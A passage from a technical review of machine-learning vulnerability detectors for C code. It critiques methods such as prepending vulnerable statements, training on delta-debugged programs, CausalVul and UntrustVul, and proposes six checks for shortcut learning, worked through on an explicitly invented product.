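| CodeBERT | −8.1 / +0.3 | +2.1 / −3.4 | −5.4 / +1.0 | −2.7 / −2.5 |
| UniXcoder | +2.9 / +9.6 | +2.8 / +5.2 | +3.1 / +2.1 | +0.1 / −0.4 |
| CodeT5 | −4.7 / +8.4 | −54.1 / +1.7 | +2.2 / +3.3 | −0.4 / +0.8 |
| LineVul | −4.7 / −0.5 | +4.6 / +4.5 | −0.03 / +2.5 | −6.8 / −3.0 |

Mark raised F1 in 7 of the 16 settings, and Prepend raised it in 11. With Mark, CodeT5's F1 on Devign fell from 58.79 to 4.67. The researchers suspect that the extra tokens pushed too much code out of the 512-token input. If a quarter of the code belongs to PVSs, Mark would leave room for only about 340 of the original tokens. But the other three models gained from Mark on the same dataset, so a failed training run seems at least as likely an explanation.

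Prepend's average gain was 1.8 points. If it were equally likely to help or hurt, it would still improve eleven or more of sixteen results about 10% of the time, so the count of improvements alone is weak evidence. The largest gain, 9.57 points for UniXcoder on D2A, raised its F1 to 66.76%, which is still below the 70% from flagging everything. The model may have learned to recognise more bugs, or it may just have flagged more code. The gains on ReVeal are more convincing, because all four models improved and flagging everything would score only 18% there.

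These annotations are unlikely to help much, because in the ten-slot function they would mark a harmless write to `buf[9]` the same way as the faulty write to `buf[11]`. They could turn Model A into Model B, but they could not turn Model B into Model C, which checks the index.

### Why the alignment rose

Prepend raised alignment with PVSs for every model on every dataset. Mean alignment rose by between 36% and 111% when measured with attribution scores, between 51% and 232% with attention, and between 38% and 79% with the interaction matrix. Steenhoek and colleagues call this strong evidence that the models learned to use the PVSs.

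However, they counted the copied tokens as PVS tokens too, which raises the overlap even if the model's scores are unrelated to PVSs. In a function of 400 tokens, 100 of which belong to PVSs, choosing 100 tokens at random gives an overlap of about 0.14. After Prepend, the input has 500 tokens, ignoring the separator, and 200 of them count as PVS tokens. Choosing 200 at random then gives an overlap of 0.25, which is 75% higher.

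In general, if PVS tokens make up a share $p$ of a function that fits within the input limit, and Prepend copies all of them, the overlap expected by chance changes from

$$\frac{p}{2-p} \quad\text{to}\quad p,$$

a relative rise of $1-p$. That could account for much of the increase with attribution scores and the interaction matrix, though the largest increases with attention are too big for it. Counting only the PVS tokens in the original code would remove the problem. Another useful control would be to prepend harmless statements of the same length, which would show whether the models use the copies because they are PVSs or because they come first.

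Higher alignment didn't reliably bring a higher F1 either. CodeBERT's F1 on Devign fell by 3.4 points although its alignment rose, and the same happened in four other settings. On D2A, alignment with Infer's buggy paths went down. The researchers could not explain this, but if they didn't count the copies as part of a path, every copied token with a high score would have lowered the overlap.

They also steered attention directly by giving PVS tokens higher weights, using a technique developed for summarising documents. This did not improve performance. Marking the sources and sinks of possible bugs did not improve it in most cases either.

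*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes *VulnLens*, a detector whose input includes written security explanations as well as code. For one TensorFlow function, the explanations describe how the program sizes its output from one input but later uses two, with no visible check that their shapes are compatible. This is closer to describing the bug than a PVS annotation is. The detector's F1 was 77.2%, compared with 69.9% for one trained on code alone. F1 fell to 67.1% when the researchers removed the explanations from the trained detector's input, so the detector relied on them heavily. The gain shows that the explanations contain useful information, but not that the detector became better at reading code.

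### Training on shortened programs

Another approach changes the training examples instead of the input. Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, tried to raise signal-aware recall (SAR), which counts a detection only if the function still contains the bug after delta debugging has shrunk it.

They first changed only the order of training, from the simplest functions to the most complex. They measured complexity in several ways, including the number of lines and an estimate of how difficult the code is to write or understand. For a graph network on s-bAbI, ordering by difficulty raised the ratio of SAR to recall by 32%. The ratio did not improve for the convolutional and recurrent networks, stayed the same on Juliet, and rose by only 3.5% on D2A.

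Their other method adds simplified programs to the training set. It produces them by applying delta debugging to each training function, without using a classifier. At each step, it checks that the shortened version compiles, then runs Infer on it. It adds the version to the training set as vulnerable if Infer finds only the original bug, and as safe if Infer finds no bug. The network therefore trains on many similar short programs whose labels depend on whether the bug is still there.

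On s-bAbI, adding half as many simplified programs as original functions raised the graph network's SAR from about 45% of recall to almost 96%. Adding more ordinary programs did not have this effect. The table shows the results on Juliet, in percent. The strict SAR counts a bug as surviving only if Infer still detects it, while the lenient SAR also counts it if the faulty line remains.

| Simplified programs added | F1 | SAR, strict | SAR, lenient |
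|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 12.8 | 48.4 |
| 10% of the original number | 99.9 | 15.4 | 51.1 |
| 50% | 99.9 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| 100% | 99.9 | 43.3 | 65.3 |
| All (about 960%) | 99.9 | 61.8 | 74.8 |

F1 stayed at 99.9% while strict SAR rose almost fivefold, so on this data F1 doesn't measure how much a network depends on the bug. The size of the improvement is less certain, because a graph network in the 2020 study that introduced SAR reached a lenient SAR of 77%, slightly more than the best result here, on a larger selection of Juliet functions and without any simplified programs.

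The training examples also closely resemble the test, because delta debugging produces both the shortened programs the network trains on and those used to measure its SAR. A network trained on thousands of shortened, bug-free programs labelled safe should raise fewer false alarms on such programs, even if it still uses shortcuts on full-length functions. The comparison with ordinary extra programs doesn't rule this out, because those programs weren't shortened. Testing the retrained network on fixed twins would be more informative.

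On D2A, where the original recall left room for improvement, recall rose by 22.1% and the ratio of SAR to recall by 13.3%. This suggests simplified programs can also help with detection. But D2A is small, and the researchers had no spare functions to test whether any additional data would have helped as much.

### Averaging out the names

The methods described so far try to steer a model towards the bug. In *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2023) instead tried to remove two shortcuts, the names of variables and the names of library functions.

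They first tested whether models use these names. Random renaming had almost no effect on Devign and lowered F1 on Big-Vul by at most 4 points. They then gave vulnerable functions variable names that are common only in safe training functions, and gave safe functions names common only in vulnerable ones. This lowered CodeBERT's F1 from 61% to 52% on Devign and from 36% to 21% on Big-Vul. In one function with a memory leak, the new names reduced the probability of "vulnerable" from 0.95 to 0.23. Tests with random names can evidently miss a shortcut that depends on particular names. Inserting code that never runs but contains library calls typical of the other class lowered F1 on Big-Vul to about 10%.

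Their training method, *CausalVul*, gives the final classification layers two vectors. One, $r$, represents the function itself. The other, $m$, comes from the early layers of the network and represents a different function with the same label, chosen or altered to share names with the first. The researchers hope that the layers will learn the connection between names and labels from $m$ and use $r$ for the rest. To classify a new function, the program keeps its $r$, combines it with $m$ from 40 randomly chosen training functions, and averages the results:

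$$P(\text{vulnerable}) = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40} P(\text{vulnerable} \mid r, m_i)$$

If some of the 40 functions have names typical of vulnerable code and others have names typical of safe code, the effects of the names should roughly cancel. But $r$ still comes from a function with its original names, and the method doesn't guarantee that the classifier ignores them.

Steering raised F1 on unaltered test functions by up to 5 points on Devign and 3 on Big-Vul. The gains were larger on Devign functions with misleading library calls, where the best variant raised UniXcoder's F1 from 35% to 57%. However, two of the three variants designed for library calls lowered GraphCodeBERT's F1 on the same test, from 47% to 35% and 39%. On Big-Vul functions with both kinds of misleading names, UniXcoder's F1 rose only from 5% to 10%, which is no better than flagging every function as vulnerable.

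Results on another dataset are better evidence, since the training didn't target its names. CodeBERT models trained on Big-Vul and tested on Devign gained 7 to 10 points in F1, and UniXcoder models gained 6 to 14. Rahman and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that the models focus on the root causes of vulnerabilities. However, they didn't measure overlap with the faulty lines, and a model that stops using names may rely on length or another shortcut instead.

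### Training with the faulty lines

A more direct approach is to include the reference lines in the training objective. *DCVD* (2026) describes a detector with one branch that classifies the function and another that scores each line. The loss rises when the detector misclassifies the function and when the line scores differ from the reference lines. A third loss term keeps the detector's two representations of the code consistent with each other.

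The two branches share earlier layers, so learning to find the lines may also improve the verdict. But each branch has its own output, and the line branch could rank the faulty line first while the function branch relies on a shortcut. A tester could check for this by altering the top-ranked line and seeing whether the function's verdict changes. The same caution applies to training a model's attention weights or attribution scores to match the reference lines, as Pintore and colleagues propose with their alignment score.

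*Learning to Focus* removes code instead. Its system, FocusVul, uses one model to predict which parts of a function are relevant to a vulnerability, then fine-tunes the classifier on those parts and the code they depend on. The paper reports an average relative F1 gain of 164%, which would take an F1 of 10% to about 26%. Shorter input should help when the bug would otherwise lie beyond the input limit, but the classifier then depends on the first model to select the right code.

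*VISION* (2025) uses a language model to make small changes to training functions, then trains a graph network on pairs of original and changed functions. It reports that the highlighted code tends to be more relevant after this training. The method resembles Risse and Böhme's training on vulnerable functions and their fixed versions.

### Agreement with developers in program repair

Related evidence comes from program repair, in which a language model writes a patch from a faulty function and a bug report. In *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?*, Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues (2026) studied 319 bugs in Python and Java projects. They use "attention" to mean how much the patch changes when they remove part of the bug report, not the attention weights inside the model.

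Four developers rated the importance of each section in 100 of the reports, 25 each. The researchers compared these ratings with the attention that one model, Qwen3-32B, gave each section. The average rank correlation was 0.60 when the model's patch was correct and 0.34 when it was not. The section the model attended to most was also the one the developer rated highest in 57% of successful repairs and 33% of unsuccessful ones.

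This doesn't show that the agreement caused the correct patches. A clearly written report could make it easier to identify the important section and to fix the bug. Ehsani and colleagues controlled for bug difficulty elsewhere in the study, but not in the comparison with developers. Whether the patch is correct can also affect the measurement of attention. If the model finds the right fix in the bug description, removing the description will probably ruin the patch, which counts as high attention to the section developers value most. If the original patch was wrong, removing the description may produce a similar wrong patch.

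The study also gives some reason to doubt that a model should concentrate on one decisive passage. Repairs succeeded more often when removing any of several parts changed the patch (odds ratio 2.0 after controlling for difficulty), and less often when the patch depended mostly on a single part (odds ratio 0.38).

A simple experiment could test whether steering helps here. Failed repairs tended to depend more on the section listing software versions, which rarely explains a bug. To measure attention, the researchers already had the models write patches with that section removed. Running the projects' tests on those patches would show whether removing the section turns failed repairs into successful ones.

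## Checks to run before trusting a reported score

A reviewer or buyer can check a reported score in six steps, ordered roughly from least to most effort. The steps require a test set with reference lines and the patched version of each vulnerable function.

| Step | What it needs | Result that should cause doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that the faulty lines fit in the input | The tokeniser and the classifier's verdicts | The classifier flags functions about as often when their faulty lines lie beyond the limit |
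| 2. Compare with word counts, then normalise whitespace and names | The training data, a laptop and one or two reruns | Word counts do nearly as well, or the score falls after normalising |
| 3. Test on fixed twins | The patched functions | The classifier flags most of the twins too |
| 4. Delete the faulty lines, then equally many other lines | Someone to confirm that the first deletion removed the bug | Both deletions change about as many verdicts |
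| 5. Measure alignment with two explainers | The model's weights | Neither explainer clearly beats chance and its own result on scrambled weights |
| 6. Score the written reasons | The documented cause of each bug and a judge | Many correct verdicts come with a wrong reason |

### The steps applied to an invented product

Suppose a vendor sells a small language model that labels C functions and adds a one-sentence reason after each label. The model reads at most 1,024 tokens. On a test set of 1,000 vulnerable and 9,000 safe functions, it flags 900 of the vulnerable ones (90% recall) and 300 of the safe ones. All results for this product are invented, and the example assumes that every label and reference line is right.

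Step 1 matters because long functions are common. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) found that about 49% of vulnerable functions exceed 512 tokens and 29% exceed 1,024. In the example, 250 vulnerable functions have all their faulty lines beyond the limit. The model flagged 210 of these (84%) and 690 of the other 750 vulnerable functions (92%). Those 210 verdicts must rest on something other than the faulty lines. The model also flagged 240 of the 320 safe functions that exceed the limit, which suggests that it treats length itself as a sign of vulnerability.

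For step 2, the buyer trains a simple classifier on word counts and sets its threshold so that it also raises 300 false alarms. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison between VulDeePecker, the early detector that reads short code slices, and a linear classifier that received only short token sequences. With false alarms on 2.9% of the safe slices, the linear classifier found 96% of the vulnerable ones, while VulDeePecker, with 18 times as many parameters, found 82%.

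Arp and colleagues also found that some buffer sizes occur almost only in safe slices. For instance, of 116 buffers of size 32, 115 were in safe slices. Other models could use this as a shortcut, but VulDeePecker can't have, since it never receives the numbers.

In the example, a classifier based on word counts finds 720 of the 1,000 vulnerable functions, so the product's lead is 18 points. The buyer then normalises whitespace and names in the test functions, and recall falls from 90% to 74%. Part of that fall may occur because normalised code is unfamiliar to the model. To separate this effect from the loss of formatting and names, the buyer needs to retrain the model on normalised code too. Arp and colleagues tested programs that identify a source file's author, and accuracy fell by 48% when they removed unused template code from the test files. After retraining without the templates, accuracy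 was 6% to 7% below the original. If the product's recall recovers to 83% after retraining, with false alarms still at 300, formatting and names contributed about seven points to the original recall.

The remaining steps use the product as sold, on the 750 vulnerable functions with at least one faulty line inside the limit. Step 3 gives these results for the pairs of vulnerable functions and fixed twins:

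| Verdicts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Flags only the vulnerable version | 210 |
| Flags both | 480 |
| Flags neither | 50 |
| Flags only the fixed version | 10 |

If the model ignored the fix and its verdicts varied at random, the first and last rows would be about equal. Ten pairs were reversed, so about ten of the 210 correct pairs are probably luck. That leaves about 200 functions, or 20% of the original 1,000, in which the repair changed the verdict. Since step 1 pointed to length as a possible cue, the buyer should also repeat the test with both versions padded to the same length.

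In step 4, deleting the faulty lines changes 260 of the 690 "vulnerable" verdicts to "safe". Deleting the same number of other lines, with about as many tokens, changes 90. The difference of 170 is a rough estimate of how many verdicts depend specifically on the faulty lines. Someone has to read the shortened functions, because deleting a faulty line doesn't always remove the bug. If the fault is a wrong check such as `if (i <= 10)` before a write to a ten-slot array, deleting the check leaves the write with no bounds check.

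The delta-debugging search used to calculate signal-aware recall is a more thorough but slower version of this step. On real code, it took Suneja and colleagues an average of 119 seconds per function, with a maximum of 884 seconds. At that average, 690 functions would take about 23 hours without parallel runs.

For step 5, the buyer counts how often a faulty line ranks among the first three. The results for the 690 flagged functions are:

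| Ranking | Trained model | Scrambled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36% | 35% |
| Integrated gradients | 44% | 24% |
| Longest lines first | 34% | – |
| Random order | 22% | – |

Attention does no better than sorting lines by length, and scrambling the model's weights hardly changes its score, so its result is not evidence about the model. The score for integrated gradients drops by 20 points when the weights are scrambled. This suggests that the trained model takes the faulty lines into account in some functions, which fits the result of step 4.

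In step 6, a judge compares each stated reason with the documented bug. Sun and Meng's judge checked the type of vulnerability, its root cause and how an attacker could exploit it, among other things. Here the judge accepts 310 of the 690 reasons, but in 160 of those cases the model also flagged the fixed version of the function. The model flagged the bug, gave the right reason and did not flag the fixed version for only 150 functions, 15% of the original 1,000.

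One more check uses the 210 functions whose faulty lines lay beyond the limit. If the model exactly describes a bug in code it never received, it has probably memorised the public description.

### Reading the results together

The steps often disagree, and the pattern of disagreement can point to the cause.

| Pattern | Possible explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High alignment, but failure on fixed twins | The model reacts to risky statements without checking whether they are safe here, as Model B does | Change only the decisive value, such as an index from 11 to 9 |
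| Low alignment, but success on fixed twins | The explainer or the reference lines are wrong, or the model recognises the usual style of repair | Try another explainer, and repair some bugs by hand in an unusual way |
| Success on fixed twins, but deletion has no effect | The bug is a missing check, or the model treats any added check as a sign of safety | Add an irrelevant check to the vulnerable version |
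| Word counts score as high, but only the product succeeds on fixed twins | The dataset contains a shortcut that the product doesn't need | Test on data without the shortcut |
| Normalising has no effect, but fixed twins fail | The shortcut is something other than formatting or names | Pad functions to equal length |
| Correct reason for the bug, and the same reason for its fixed twin | The model names a common fault without noticing the repair | Ask whether a specific line prevents the fault |

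No single step is enough, because a model can pass it without checking for the bug. Model B would pass the deletion and alignment tests because it reacts to the faulty write. A model that labels any function with an extra `if` as safe might pass most of the fixed-twin tests without comparing an index with a buffer's size. Steps 1, 4 and 5 also depend on the same reference lines. If those lines mark the wrong code, all three steps can be wrong in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

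Passing these checks on one dataset doesn't show that a classifier would pass on another, because each dataset has its own shortcuts, typical fixes and labelling errors. In tests by Pintore and colleagues, LineVul did well on Big-Vul functions only when its training data also came from Big-Vul. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) concludes that current deep-learning detectors are not robust enough for real deployment, and that the language models it tested did not consistently distinguish vulnerable code from its patched version. A buyer should therefore repeat at least steps 2 and 3 on recent code from the projects where the classifier will run.

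### Checking single alerts

The six steps judge a classifier as a whole, using bugs that people have already located. A developer who receives an alert on new code has no reference lines and no fixed twin. Tung, Du and colleagues (2025), in *UNTRUSTVUL*, propose a program for this situation. It takes the lines that an explainer highlighted and judges whether they could have anything to do with a vulnerability. It calls a line irrelevant if two conditions hold:

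1. The line doesn't resemble vulnerable lines from past bugs.
2. The line doesn't influence any highlighted line that does, either by controlling whether that line runs or by supplying data it uses.

The main example is a function that opens a file without checking whether an attacker has redirected the file name to another file. LineVul flagged the function with almost 100% confidence, but the faulty call to `fopen` on line 7 received only 8% of the attention, while two lines in another branch received a combined 45%.

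UntrustVul combines the two conditions into a score:

$$T = \sum_i \frac{s_i + s_{n(i)}}{1 + r_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the importance the explainer assigns to line $i$, $n(i)$ is the nearest risky-looking line that line $i$ influences, and $r_i$ is the number of steps between them. The total leaves out lines that influence no risky-looking line. If line $i$ looks risky itself, $r_i$ and the importance of $n(i)$ are both counted as 0. In the example, only line 7 looks risky, and line 3 controls whether it runs. Line 7 adds 0.08, and line 3, with an importance of 0.06, adds (0.06 + 0.08)/2 = 0.07. The total of 0.15 is low, so the program labels the alert untrustworthy.

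The formula can inflate the score because it counts the importance of a risky-looking line again for every line that leads to it. If ten lines with zero importance led directly to the `fopen` call, they would add 0.40 to the score, even though the explainer's output on the relevant code would be no better.

### How well UntrustVul works

Tung and colleagues tested the program on about 115,000 alerts that LineVul, SVulD, IVDetect and ReVeal raised on functions from Big-Vul, MegaVul, SARD and PrimeVul. More than half of the alerts came from SVulD on SARD, which is mostly artificial code. They counted an alert as untrustworthy if the intersection over union between highlighted and faulty lines was 0.5 or less. This threshold is strict, because an alert that highlights the one faulty line and one other line scores 0.5 and counts as untrustworthy.

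By this standard, 64% to 93% of the alerts were untrustworthy, depending on the detector and dataset. The detectors' confidence was little help in finding them, since its rank correlation with the overlap was between −0.19 and 0.11. UntrustVul reached an F1 of 82% to 94%, but a high F1 is easy to get when most alerts are untrustworthy. On MegaVul, where 90% of LineVul's alerts were untrustworthy, UntrustVul's F1 was 90%, while calling every alert untrustworthy would give 95%. UntrustVul's ROC-AUC of 88% on the same alerts is better evidence that it can separate trustworthy alerts from untrustworthy ones, since chance would give 50%.

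The results on Big-Vul are harder to interpret. Tung and colleagues say they used the test set, but they list 6,912 correct LineVul alerts, and the usual Big-Vul test set has only 1,055 vulnerable functions. Most of these alerts presumably come from training functions. UntrustVul learned its patterns from the same training set, so its results on the other three datasets are more informative. Its average ROC-AUC on those datasets was between 72% and 88%, depending on the detector.

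For a developer, the more useful figure is how often UntrustVul is right when it accepts an alert. Suppose 900 of 1,000 alerts are untrustworthy and UntrustVul judges 80% of each kind correctly, which is close to its reported performance. It would accept 80 trustworthy alerts and 180 untrustworthy ones, so about 31% of the accepted alerts would be trustworthy, compared with 10% of all alerts.

Tung and colleagues suggest that developers could spend less effort on the alerts UntrustVul rejects, or even discard them. Discarding them would be a mistake, because the evaluation covers only alerts on functions labelled vulnerable. In the same calculation, UntrustVul would reject 740 alerts, all on functions with a bug somewhere. It is safer to treat a rejection as a warning not to rely on the highlighted lines. The evaluation also doesn't show how UntrustVul handles false alarms, which make up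 a large part of the alerts developers receive.

### Its dependence on past vulnerabilities

UntrustVul's first condition depends on what past vulnerable lines look like. Tung and colleagues started with 8,736 vulnerable functions from Big-Vul's training set. They used a language model and four static analysers to discard fixes that seemed unrelated to the vulnerability, which left 2,706 functions with about 26,000 vulnerable lines. They then trained three classifiers, built on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, to tell these lines from harmless ones, and UntrustVul takes their majority vote.

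Like UntrustVul, LineVul is built on CodeBERT and learned from Big-Vul, so UntrustVul may share some of the shortcuts it is meant to expose. UntrustVul also does worse on some types of vulnerability. It missed 40% of the untrustworthy alerts for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run malicious code, compared with 21% for general memory-buffer errors. But the cross-site scripting figure is based on only about 150 untrustworthy alerts.

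Tung and colleagues argue that most new vulnerabilities resemble old ones and say 0.1% are truly novel. They take that figure from an introductory web page on zero-day vulnerabilities, but a zero-day is a flaw unknown to the developer and need not be a new kind of flaw.

They also inserted the irrelevant lines into other functions as code that never runs, and trained on the result. UniXcoder's F1 on SARD rose from 14% to 59%, but CausalVul, the earlier method that averages out names, had already reached 56%. The overlap with the faulty lines rose only from 0.05 to 0.07, so the gain in F1 is little evidence that the model had learned to find the bug.

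### What a published score should come with

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on machine learning in security and found at least three of ten common pitfalls in each. Several of their recommendations apply directly to vulnerability classifiers:

- Check a random sample of the labels by hand, but don't remove uncertain examples from the test set.
- Set the test data aside before any preprocessing, and choose thresholds on separate validation data.
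- Include simple models and tools that don't use machine learning in the comparison.
- Use explainers to look for shortcuts, and decide in advance which correlations are acceptable for the purpose.
- Add newer data to well-known datasets, and test under realistic conditions where possible.
- Report precision and recall, and discuss false alarms in light of how rare vulnerabilities are.

The invented product's precision would be much lower in a project where vulnerable functions are rarer. On the test set, where one function in ten is vulnerable, its precision is 75%. In a project where one in a hundred is vulnerable, it would raise 90 correct alerts and 330 false ones per 10,000 functions, a precision of 21%.

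More recent guidance also covers problems specific to language models. Evertz and colleagues found at least one of nine pitfalls in each of 72 papers from 2023 and 2024, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. One pitfall is leakage, and F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11 when the researchers added 20% of the test data to the fine-tuning data. They also recommend naming the exact model version, since a product name such as ChatGPT can refer to several models over time.

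*When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), a review of detectors that need few labelled examples, proposes a minimum checklist for reports. The checklist covers what the labels mean, which version of the dataset the researchers used, how they removed duplicates and split the data, and what they did to prevent leakage. It also includes tests on other projects whenever a paper claims that its results generalise. A vendor of a vulnerability classifier could add two items that take little effort: the share of faulty lines that fit within the input limit, and the counts for all four outcomes when the classifier is tested on faulty code paired with its fixed version.
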